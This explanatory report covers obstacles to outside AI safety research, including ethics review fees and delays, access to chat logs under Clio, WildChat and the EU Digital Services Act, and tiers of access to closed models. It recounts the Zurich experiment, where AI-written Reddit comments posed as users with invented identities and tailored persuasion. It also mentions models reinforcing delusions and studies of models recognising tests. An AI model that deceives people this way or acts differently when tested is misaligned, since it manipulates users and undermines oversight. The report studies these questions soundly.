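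Access to a model doesn't help much if the conditions discourage the research. DuPont's claims on later discoveries made with the mice seem to have held back applied work, even when scientists could easily get the mice. An AI company that gives researchers generous access but keeps a veto over publication could similarly discourage work that might embarrass it.

Research access depends on whoever controls the resource continuing to provide it. Nagaraj and colleagues point out that society benefits from research on confidential data, while the data provider bears the cost and the privacy risk. Providers are therefore likely to offer less access than would be best for everyone. AI companies have the same problem and also have trade secrets to protect. The mouse agreements worked partly because DuPont kept its commercial rights, so a deal that protects a company's main business is probably easier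 to get and more likely to last.

For research on dangerous capabilities, the pathogen rules are a better guide than Landsat, because sharing a model without its safeguards is more likely to hurt people than sharing a satellite image. Experience with those rules suggests two ways to limit the damage to small teams. Funders can pay for security as well as research, since pathogen research kept growing while money was plentiful. Regulators can also drop requirements that protect nobody. Casman thought even making the paperwork "less absurd" would help, and gave the records of tiny transfers within a single laboratory as an example.

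## How does ethics approval affect who can run AI safety studies on people?

Ethics approval irritates most university researchers, but it isn't the main thing that stops them from studying people. It can be a much bigger problem for nonprofits and independent researchers, who usually have no ethics board of their own and must pay a commercial one or find a partner.

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17. Survey respondents rated barriers to research on people from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Ethics compliance averaged 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of funding and 1.8 for lack of participants. Respondents may have counted some of the wait for approval as lack of time, so 1.0 is probably a little low.

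Technical researchers rated ethics compliance at 1.6, compared with 0.67 for sociotechnical researchers, who study AI's effects on society and do more research on people. Perhaps approval gets easier with practice, or people who dislike seeking it stick to technical work.

About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia, so the survey average is a poor guide to conditions at organizations without an ethics board. Three interviewees from nonprofits and industry said the lack of formal ethics review there was an obstacle, particularly for high-risk studies. One of them, a manager at a nonprofit, works around the problem by funding fellowships for university students.

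### When a study needs approval

In the US, the main rules for research on people are in a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply similar standards to all their research. A study involves human subjects if the researcher collects information about living people by interacting with them, or uses private information that could identify them. Someone who sends a model dangerous questions and scores the answers does neither, so most model tests don't need approval from an ethics board.

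The need for ethics approval is less clear when people help with the scoring. *ReasoningShield* (2025), a study of how to detect unsafe reasoning in AI models, had experts label text as safe or unsafe and judged that this wasn't human-subjects research. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, also used outside raters, but a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University in Israel approved that part. Both decisions may be right, because the US definition depends partly on whether researchers are studying the raters' own opinions and behaviour or just using their labour, and other countries draw the line differently.

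Studies that do involve human subjects fall into three groups in the US:

- **Exempt:** This includes many surveys and interviews, and brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance. If the experiment deceives people, they must have agreed to that possibility.
- **Expedited:** One or more experienced board members review a study that poses minimal risk.
- **Full board:** The whole board meets to discuss a riskier study.

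Universities usually want their ethics office, rather than the researcher, to decide whether a study is exempt. Molly Klote, who ran the US government's human research protection office until July 2025, called sorting projects into these categories a "huge administrative headache". She was adapting an online tool to guide researchers through the decision, but *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the work stopped when the government dismissed her.

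The UK has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. NHS committees review research on patients and certain other groups, and universities review most other studies by their own staff and students. A study of how the general public uses chatbots would normally go to a university committee, which an independent researcher doesn't have.

### What researchers without a university pay

A US nonprofit that uses private money may have no legal duty to get ethics approval for a study of adult volunteers, but it often needs approval to publish. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors whether they obtained approval or an equivalent review, though it accepts that requirements vary between countries and institutions. Computer security researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said that approval often mattered for getting a paper accepted. Some interviewees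 outside the US had no ethics board to ask. Boards don't normally approve a study after it has happened, so a team that skips review can't easily get approval later.

A review by a commercial ethics board can cost several thousand dollars. University of Illinois Chicago's *IRB Fees* lists a price of $6,099, effective January 2026, for an initial review by WCG, a large commercial board. That price is for the university's industry-sponsored studies, so a small nonprofit might get a different quote.

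Some boards are cheaper. Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that runs research in developing countries, also reviews other organisations' projects. The table compares its fees, from *IRB Revised Fee Schedule October 2022* (2022), with what two universities charge for industry-sponsored research, from the Chicago list and West Virginia University's *Review and Administrative Fee Schedule for Industry-Sponsored Studies* (2026).

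| Board | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations for Poverty Action, including $500 administrative fee | $2,300 | $2,300 | $3,000 |
| University of Illinois Chicago | $1,050 | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| West Virginia University | $1,125 | $2,000 | $3,400 |

Just confirming that a study is exempt can cost more than $2,000. Both universities also charge $550 for a change to the protocol.

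These fees hardly matter for a big trial. WCG's $6,099 fee would be 0.3% of the $1.9 million cost of the trial with 153 novices, but 61% of a $10,000 online experiment's budget. Even the nonprofit board's $2,300 fee would be 23% of that budget.

Academics often pay nothing for ethics review. According to UC Irvine's *IRB Review Fees*, the university charges $2,940 for industry-sponsored studies but nothing when federal, state or foundation money pays for the research and its own board reviews it. But in July 2025, Georgetown University began charging for research funded by foundations and nonprofits, according to its *IRB Fees*.

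### How long boards take, and how much they disagree

The time to approval varies widely. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual time for expedited review at under two weeks at most US institutions. But the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *ISMMS October December 2024 Quarterly Report* gives a median of 63 days for expedited review and 61 days for full board review. A 63-day wait would take up about a third of a six-month fellowship.

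Approval times normally include the time researchers take to answer questions, so boards aren't responsible for all of the delay. Some delay is avoidable, though. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, cites a trial of "real-time" review that reduced the average wait from 63 days to 18.8.

The clearest evidence that approval times are inconsistent comes from a European study of brain injury that sent the same protocol to many boards. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median wait of 114 days. Centres in Serbia and Romania had approval after one day, whereas one in the UK waited 535 days. The study only observed patients, so differences in risk can't explain much of that gap.

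*The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* summarises earlier research in which ethics boards gave different and sometimes contradictory rulings on the same study.

The security researchers also said that most boards lacked the expertise to advise on the design of technical studies and usually didn't examine these studies in detail. An AI safety team could therefore get a quick approval that does little to protect participants, or a cautious board could ask for safeguards the study doesn't need.

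### The studies most affected

A human uplift trial tests whether AI makes people better at a task. The trial with 153 novices is an extreme case, because participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours of paid time in total. Under the terms in the recruitment materials, anyone could withdraw and still be paid for the hours they had worked.

The board's speed probably mattered more to this team than its price. On the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the pipetting test because so few participants were passing it and moving on, and the board approved the change. At Mount Sinai, the median wait for a full board to approve a change was 40 days, which would have used up most of the eight weeks.

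Even at this size, the trial was too small to be conclusive. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet alone and 40% with AI, but the actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A more conclusive trial would need more people or more time, and either would cost far more than the ethics fee.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. After a trial of its protocol on volunteers, the paper concludes that a detailed description of how people use the AI would be more useful. A small team could run that kind of study. It would help explain how AI changes people's behaviour, but a handful of participants is too few to measure how much AI raises the success rate.

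Computer-based tasks are another cheaper option. Zhang recruited 57 novices, 47 of whom had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Such a study still involves human subjects, but it doesn't need a biosafety committee. A trial of whether AI helps novices with hacking would be similar, except that the team would need an isolated network so nobody could attack a real computer.

Persuasion experiments can be cheap per person, and many participants take part from home. In one of the largest, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities measured how conversations with 19 language models changed people's political views. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part. At an assumed £2 each, payments to participants alone would exceed £150,000. A team could run a much smaller version for a few thousand pounds, and a US board may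 well exempt it if participants agree in advance to a short, harmless conversation.

Studies of emotional reliance on chatbots are harder to exempt because the possible harm builds up over time. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused either. An ethics board would reasonably ask how researchers will notice that someone is in distress and what they'll do about it. A university with a psychology department can answer those questions more easily than a small team of engineers can.

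Money is still a bigger barrier than ethics approval to many of these studies. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had fully planned a $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI, but abandoned it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. Researchers in every discipline valued research on people more than they practised it, which fits the idea that the field's agenda is too narrow. Ethics approval probably explains only a small part of the gap between valuing this research and doing it.

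### The Zurich experiment on Reddit users

An ethics board's involvement doesn't guarantee that a study will respect the people in it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments while posing as ordinary users, without telling the members or the volunteer moderators. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

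Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In part of the experiment, a second model guessed a member's age, gender and politics from their previous posts so that the first could tailor its argument.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in advance and warned that this study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

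When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many members were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university also said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

A committee with the power to block the study might have prevented this, but only if it had chosen to. Under the Common Rule, the study couldn't have been exempt as a harmless experiment, because nobody had agreed to take part. But a US board can waive consent if it thinks the risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable otherwise. Some boards might have granted that waiver, since nobody faced physical danger.

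The loss of trust also affects researchers who had nothing to do with the Zurich experiment. A moderator who remembers it has good reason to turn down the next team, even one that plans to ask permission and disclose everything. A well-known university may be able to reassure people, but an unknown nonprofit will find it harder.

### Did a single review save time?

When several institutions collaborate, each may want its own board to approve the study. Since January 2018, the NIH has required most multi-site studies it funds to use a single board instead. The Common Rule added a similar requirement for federally funded research in 2020. SACHRP, the health department's advisory committee on human research, had opposed an NIH mandate as premature. It pointed out that many other committees and offices also delay research.

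Single review has had mixed results. pharmaphorum's *Don't sweat an FDA sIRB mandate in clinical research*, an opinion piece in favour of single review, cites a flu vaccine trial in which approval took 81 days on average with a single board and 121 with local ones. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the first hospital took 11 months to get approval through a shared board, but later ones took about a month each.

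In other cases, single review saved no time at the start or even caused delays. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that a shared board for dental research didn't shorten initial approvals between 2014 and 2025, although it made later changes and renewals easier. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes a trial that started two months late because single review took longer than expected.

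One reason is that each institution stays responsible for research at its own site. Green and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of people who run these systems, found that most institutions still ask for an internal submission and that some effectively repeat the whole review. The lead researcher's team also has to relay messages between the board and all the other sites, often without training or money for it.

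They also found that single review can be more trouble than it's worth for low-risk studies, since each local board might have approved the study within two weeks. Many AI safety studies on people are low-risk. Others recruit everyone online through one institution and never need a second board.

Nobody has properly measured the policy's overall effect. Klote told Defino that "no one has collected data" on whether the requirement works, and her plan to test it experimentally stalled after her dismissal. The government still wants to extend it. In *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up medical trials, HHS promises major reform of ethics boards. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reports that the reform includes a single board for multi-site industry trials. That change would require a formal rule, which could take more than a year.

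### Do AI companies face the same review?

An AI company that pays for its own research usually doesn't need ethics approval to study people. Such research generally falls outside the Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with human subjects, unless the company is testing something like a medical device. A few states, such as Maryland, extend the federal rules to private research, and consumer protection and privacy laws still apply. But a company can normally show two versions of a chatbot to different customers and compare their behaviour without asking an ethics board. A university researcher would need approval for the same study, or at least a ruling that it was exempt.

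The best-known example is a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, that changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether it affected their emotions. Two of the authors had ties to Cornell University, but the university's review board decided it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. Two of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed still mentioned the experiment as an ethical failure.

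Companies can choose to use a commercial ethics board or work with a university, and they have an incentive to do so for research they hope to publish, but not for internal product tests. So ethics rules can slow down an outside researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent, while the company that made it can study the same question on millions of users. Lighter rules for outsiders or independent review of the riskiest company experiments would reduce this imbalance, but independent review would protect more people.

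### The case for review, and how small teams can get it

Ethics review requires an ambitious researcher to get approval from someone with no stake in the results before studying people. This independent check matters most when participants can't easily judge the risk. A lonely person who signs up for a month of conversations with a chatbot may not know how attached they could become. The security researchers also valued boards for sharing responsibility and catching small flaws in their designs, although they rarely said that review made them think deeply about ethics.

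Pearce argues that the delays ethics boards cause kill more people than the boards save, and that dying patients should have more say over the risks they take. Min-Fu Tsan replies that Pearce has no data showing that boards delay trials. Pearce has the better evidence on delay, but his moral argument doesn't apply well to AI safety, because participants in a persuasion experiment don't urgently need a treatment. Delaying a study that would have exposed a dangerous model could still harm the public, but that's a reason to review studies faster rather than to stop reviewing them.

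The simplest option for a small team is to find a university collaborator whose ethics board will review the study. The collaborator has to take real responsibility for the research, so this works best when they want to be involved anyway. It's also sensible for the university to submit the application, since its staff do this regularly and the team may do it only once.

If both organisations are carrying out the research, they can sign a reliance agreement, under which one accepts the other's ethics review. SMART IRB, a US scheme funded by the NIH, offers a standard version. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 institutions have joined and don't have to negotiate new terms for each study. Only organisations with their own ethics board must pass a quality assessment to join.

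Ethics board agreements can take months to sign, so it helps small teams to start early. Linke and colleagues run the shared board for a network of stroke trials, whose sites typically signed their first agreements in about a month. Replacing those agreements later took more than 100 days on average, partly because the old ones hadn't expired and nobody felt any urgency. An independent researcher with no organisation to sign for them will probably need a commercial board or a formal affiliation instead.

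AI safety nonprofits could also set up a shared board. Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit, already reviews other organisations' studies, and a board that specialised in AI could recruit the technical experts that ordinary boards lack. It would also need members from outside the field, and funding that didn't depend on approving every application. A funder could cover the board's fixed costs and let small teams use it for free, as some universities do for their academics.

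## Who can study how people really use AI systems?

AI companies can study how millions of people use their systems, while outside researchers mostly rely on conversations that users volunteer. An EU law gives outsiders a right to request data from the largest online services, and it will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But regulators had approved no requests for private data by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after applications opened.

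### Why testing the model isn't enough

Some safety problems appear only when ordinary people use a model for a long time. A researcher can check in an afternoon whether a chatbot agrees with one delusional message, but a real delusion may build up over thousands of messages. To detect dependence, researchers need records of the same person over weeks or months. People who use AI for fraud or hacking rarely volunteer for studies, and they may spread a task across several accounts.

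The quality of medical advice from language models also depends on what people ask. In a trial with 1,298 people in the UK, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found that language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of medical scenarios. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details. The scenarios were invented, so researchers would need real conversations to see what sick people type.

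Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that outsiders need data on AI systems in everyday use. A model can behave differently depending on the product built around it. For example, a business that connects to a model through an API (an interface for other software) may not have the safeguards of the consumer app. The companies that can see the resulting harm have commercial reasons to play it down, and only they hold the logs and incident reports. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to be able to query these records through a standard interface, and they think companies would need some protection from lawsuits to agree.

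Access to data alone probably wouldn't produce the missing research. Companies already had the data, but Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and persuasion, compared with 6% of academic papers. However, their sample ended in March 2025, before several of the largest company studies came out.

### What companies learn from their own logs

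Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in December 2024 to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. It works in four steps:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations that have similar summaries.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group and sorts the groups into broader categories.
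4. The system discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone.

Analysts can then see what share of conversations concern a topic such as web development, but not what any one person wrote. Anthropic first tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic then ran Clio on a million real conversations.

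The fourth step protects privacy but can hide rare events. If three people ask for help with an unusual kind of attack, their group may be too small to appear. Outsiders see only the published summaries, while Anthropic's safety staff can trace suspicious groups back to accounts. The staff used this ability to find a network generating spam for search engines.

Strauss and colleagues also object that Clio covered people who use Anthropic's app but not businesses that use the API. Anthropic has since published an analysis of API traffic, though it was about which tasks businesses automate rather than what goes wrong.

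OpenAI and academic economists published a similar study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in September 2025, using automated classifiers so that nobody had to read the messages. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The sample excluded people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of model training, and banned accounts. The first two exclusions make sense for privacy, but together the three remove many of the people whom researchers on dependence and misuse most want to study.

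Companies have a large advantage in measuring rare harms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but an outside team that recruited 1,000 typical users could expect to find fewer than one. In January 2026 Anthropic researchers reported, from a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. An outside team with 10,000 donated conversations could expect to find about eight such cases.

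These disclosures are valuable, and neither company had to make them. But outsiders can't check the estimates without access to the conversations, and a slightly broader definition of "possible signs" could double the total. A company can also decide not to ask an embarrassing question, or not to publish the answer.

### Volunteered logs, partnerships and purchases

The best-known public collection is WildChat, from a team at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere. The team ran a public website where people could use OpenAI's models for free if they agreed to let the team collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, it gathered a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses. A student can download the main version and start work the same day.

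WildChat is a poor guide to typical use. The team hosted its chatbot on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers, and users didn't need an account, which probably attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous. The dataset has only about five conversations per IP address, so researchers can't use it to follow someone's relationship with a chatbot over months.

By contrast, the 19 people who donated their chat logs to the study by Moore and colleagues contributed more than 20,000 messages each on average, enough for researchers to follow a delusion as it developed. But researchers can't tell from such a self-selected group how common the harm is. Donation is still the most accessible source of data for a small team, because no AI company has to agree. The team needs ethics approval, somewhere safe to store the logs, and participants willing to hand over very private conversations.

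Some researchers instead work with a company. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a study that combined an analysis of emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations with a survey of over 4,000 users. Strauss and colleagues warn that academic partnerships typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish.

Buying logs is possible but often unethical. The security firm Koi reported in December 2025 that browser extensions with more than eight million users had been copying people's AI conversations and passing them on for marketing analysis. Few of those users probably knew, and an ethics board could reasonably refuse to let a university buy such data. Companies that route requests between users and models also have logs. One of them, OpenRouter, published a study of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with the investment firm Andreessen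 Horowitz, but the study relied mainly on information about the requests rather than their text.

| Route | Scale | Consent | Main sampling bias | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own analysis | 1–1.5 million conversations in the studies above | Terms of service | One company's users, sometimes without minors or banned accounts | The company |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations in the first release | Explicit, including publication | Technical and anonymous users | Anyone can reuse it; collecting it meant paying for the models |
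| Donated logs | 391,562 messages from 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study | Explicit, for research | People with a reason to take part | Teams with ethics approval and secure storage |
| Partnership | More than 3 million conversations in the OpenAI and MIT study | Terms of service, plus consent for surveys | One company's users | Partners the company chooses |
| Purchase | Potentially millions of users | Often doubtful | Users of the seller's product | Anyone who can pay and justify it |

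### The EU's right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include harm to mental well-being, minors, public health and elections. These categories should cover many questions about delusion, dependence and medical advice.

Researchers have a fairly open route to public data, such as posts on a social network. They apply to the company and don't need an affiliation, as the Commission confirmed when it fined X. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the decision also found that access charges can unlawfully restrict research. But this route is of little use for studying chatbots, because nearly all chatbot conversations are private.

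For private data, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher". The rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), and the Irish regulator explains them in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025). The process goes like this:

1. The researcher proves affiliation with a research organisation. This can be a university or a civil society group that does scientific research, but an independent researcher doesn't qualify.
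2. The researcher declares independence from commercial interests, names the project's funders and promises to publish the results free of charge.
3. The application explains why the project needs this data for this period, and how the team will protect it.
4. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The second regulator always makes the decision.
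5. Within 80 working days, that regulator sends the company a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
6. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
7. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, at its own expense. This can add up to 65 working days, although the regulator may decline to take part.

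A contested request could therefore take almost eight months even if everyone met the deadlines, which is longer than a six-month fellowship.

The independence rule could exclude some of the best-qualified people. Coimisiún na Meán says disclosing a commercial interest isn't enough, so a nonprofit that OpenAI pays to test its models would probably struggle to get data about ChatGPT.

The security evidence that applicants must provide favours organisations with specialist staff. Applicants have to identify the risks and describe their protections, which may include encryption, access controls, staff training, and plans for responding to breaches and destroying the data. Those who want personal data also need a legal basis for using it and evidence that they have assessed the privacy risks. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) reports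 a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that applicants must also follow the ISO 27001 and 27002 security standards. A university security office may already follow them, while a three-person nonprofit would probably have to start from scratch.

Small teams can get some free help. The Center for User Rights' *Online tool for data protection concepts* takes applicants through a form and emails them the data protection documents they need. But *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes how researchers need data access to win a grant, yet need money to pursue data access.

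### What has happened since October 2025

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, though some asked about AI features. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained data by then. On 16 September, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request for access.

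*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a refusal. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the process. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven criteria.

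Goanta and Iamnitchi even failed to prove that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. Their application also fell short on commercial independence, security, the justification for the data and the plans for publishing results. They had used the standards that had won them research grants, and concluded that this was "an institutional application with a researcher's face". They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

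So working at a university wasn't enough, and a team without those specialists would have even less chance. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation, and they accept that data this sensitive deserves strict safeguards. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants should do better.

An approval would cover only one project on one platform. A team that wanted to compare ChatGPT with Google would have to apply twice, and it would need a new application to add a colleague, ask a different question or keep the data for longer. It couldn't show the data to peer reviewers either. These rules add work to each application, and they prevent even a large institution from spreading that work over many projects.

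The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. If a researcher applied for data access at the start of January, the 80 working days would run until about the end of April. The Irish regulator would presumably decide, since OpenAI's European base is in Ireland. That regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), so a queue there could delay most applications.

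It isn't clear whether the right covers ordinary chats. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators disagree, researchers could study how ChatGPT selects news sources but might not get access to the long personal conversations in which delusions develop. The right also doesn't cover companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users, even if their users become dependent on them.

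### A worked example with hospital notes

Medical researchers can avoid chat logs by testing a model on real patient records, but then they must follow the record holder's rules. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a chatbot flags dangerous drug combinations in 1,000 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC. PhysioNet's ban on sharing records with third parties prohibits pasting the notes into ChatGPT. Rewording them first probably wouldn't help, since the ban also covers datasets derived from MIMIC.

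The table assumes that each note has 3,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. A closed model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and the open-weight model runs for ten hours on two rented chips at $4 an hour each. A clinician costs $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to write an invented note.

| Option | Allowed? | Direct cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC notes in an ordinary chatbot app | No | – | – |
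| Open-weight model on the researcher's own machine | Yes, and PhysioNet recommends it | Almost nothing, or perhaps $10,000 for a new machine | Installing and securing it |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Yes, if the provider can't keep or read the notes | $80 | Setting up the account securely |
| Closed model through a suitable cloud service | Yes, with no retention, training or human review | $40 | Getting the right contract and settings |
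| Invented notes in an ordinary chatbot app | Yes, because they contain no MIMIC data | About $16,700 | Making them realistic |

Running either kind of model costs less than $100, so the main burden is staff time and uncertainty about the cloud provider's terms. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, but researchers had to apply to Microsoft to turn off human review. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, every user needs individual access, so a doctor who reads the notes to check the chatbot's answers must also get credentials.

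A small team can manage all this, unlike an application for ChatGPT's logs, but it would learn less about real use. The cloud version of a closed model may lack the consumer app's instructions and safeguards, and a doctor's discharge note is very different from a worried patient's question.

### The privacy case against releasing chat logs

Removing names doesn't make conversations anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days, *New York Times* reporters had identified a 62-year-old woman in Georgia from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually longer and more revealing than searches.

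Consent doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests they examined in WildChat, because people paste in whole letters and documents. Those documents often mention friends or colleagues who never consented. In 2025, some ChatGPT users ticked a box that let search engines list their shared conversations, apparently without understanding what it meant, and OpenAI withdrew the feature. Nobody can reliably withdraw a conversation once strangers have downloaded it.

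This is a strong argument against publishing logs, but a much weaker one against the controlled access that Strauss and colleagues propose. A system like OpenSAFELY could run researchers' code on the logs and release only the totals. The EU rules already let a regulator require a secure environment, and its operator must provide enough computing power for the project. Ideally, an independent organisation would run the system, because researchers would otherwise have to trust the company not to leave out awkward records.

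Researchers can't answer every question from totals. Someone has to read at least some conversations to check whether a classifier can distinguish a delusion from a short story. The safest way to get those conversations is to ask users for permission. A request inside the chatbot would reach a far broader group than a survey that attracts people who have already come to harm, but only the company can show users that request.

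## Which outside researchers get deeper access to closed models?

Most outside researchers get the same access to a closed model as any paying customer. A few organisations, mostly specialist nonprofits, negotiate deeper access, which can include early versions of a model, its raw reasoning or a desk inside the company. The AI companies choose which organisations get this access.

### What researchers need

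Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" in 2022. Under his definition, which Bucknall and Trager quote, the controls should stop people from using the system to do harm and from modifying or copying it to escape the restrictions.

Those aims make sense for the public, but they get in the way of safety research. To find out how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, a researcher has to try to remove them. Safety researchers therefore often need exceptions to the controls, and the developer decides who gets them.

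Bucknall and Trager sorted what researchers might need into five types of access:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts automatically, and ideally seeing how likely the model thought each possible next word was.
- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further.
- **Inspecting:** looking at the numbers inside the model.
- **Modifying:** changing those numbers to see what happens.
- **Background information:** learning how the company built and trained the model, and getting related models of different sizes for comparison.

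Researchers interviewed in 2023 said that most tests of a model's abilities needed only sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. But without background information about a model, researchers often couldn't say why it behaved as it did. If one model deceives users more than another, for example, the cause might be its size, its training data or its safety training, and an outsider can't tell which.

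Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers. It would offer word probabilities, fine-tuning and related models, and would keep old versions available so that a company couldn't retire a model halfway through a study. Researchers have since gained another reason to want special access, because newer models reason in writing before they answer and companies often show customers only a summary of this reasoning.

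### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The table adds an example of a study that each level would allow.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | Measure how long a software task the model can complete |
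| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal values, such as word probabilities | Substantial | Look for internal signs that the model knows it is being tested |
| AL3 | White-box: all the internals, plus fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Train the model to help with hacking and see how dangerous it becomes |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the results. They treat testing time separately. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability when they have little time and only black-box access.

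A small team would need more than permission to do some of this work. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outsiders reviewed the method and results instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise it requires. Anyone can now legally fine-tune gpt-oss, but a three-person team would still struggle to run that study.

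### What the EU Code of Practice promises

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, is the closest thing model evaluators have to a right of access. Signatories promise to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to their most capable models, information about them and time to test them. They also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access after release, and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants.

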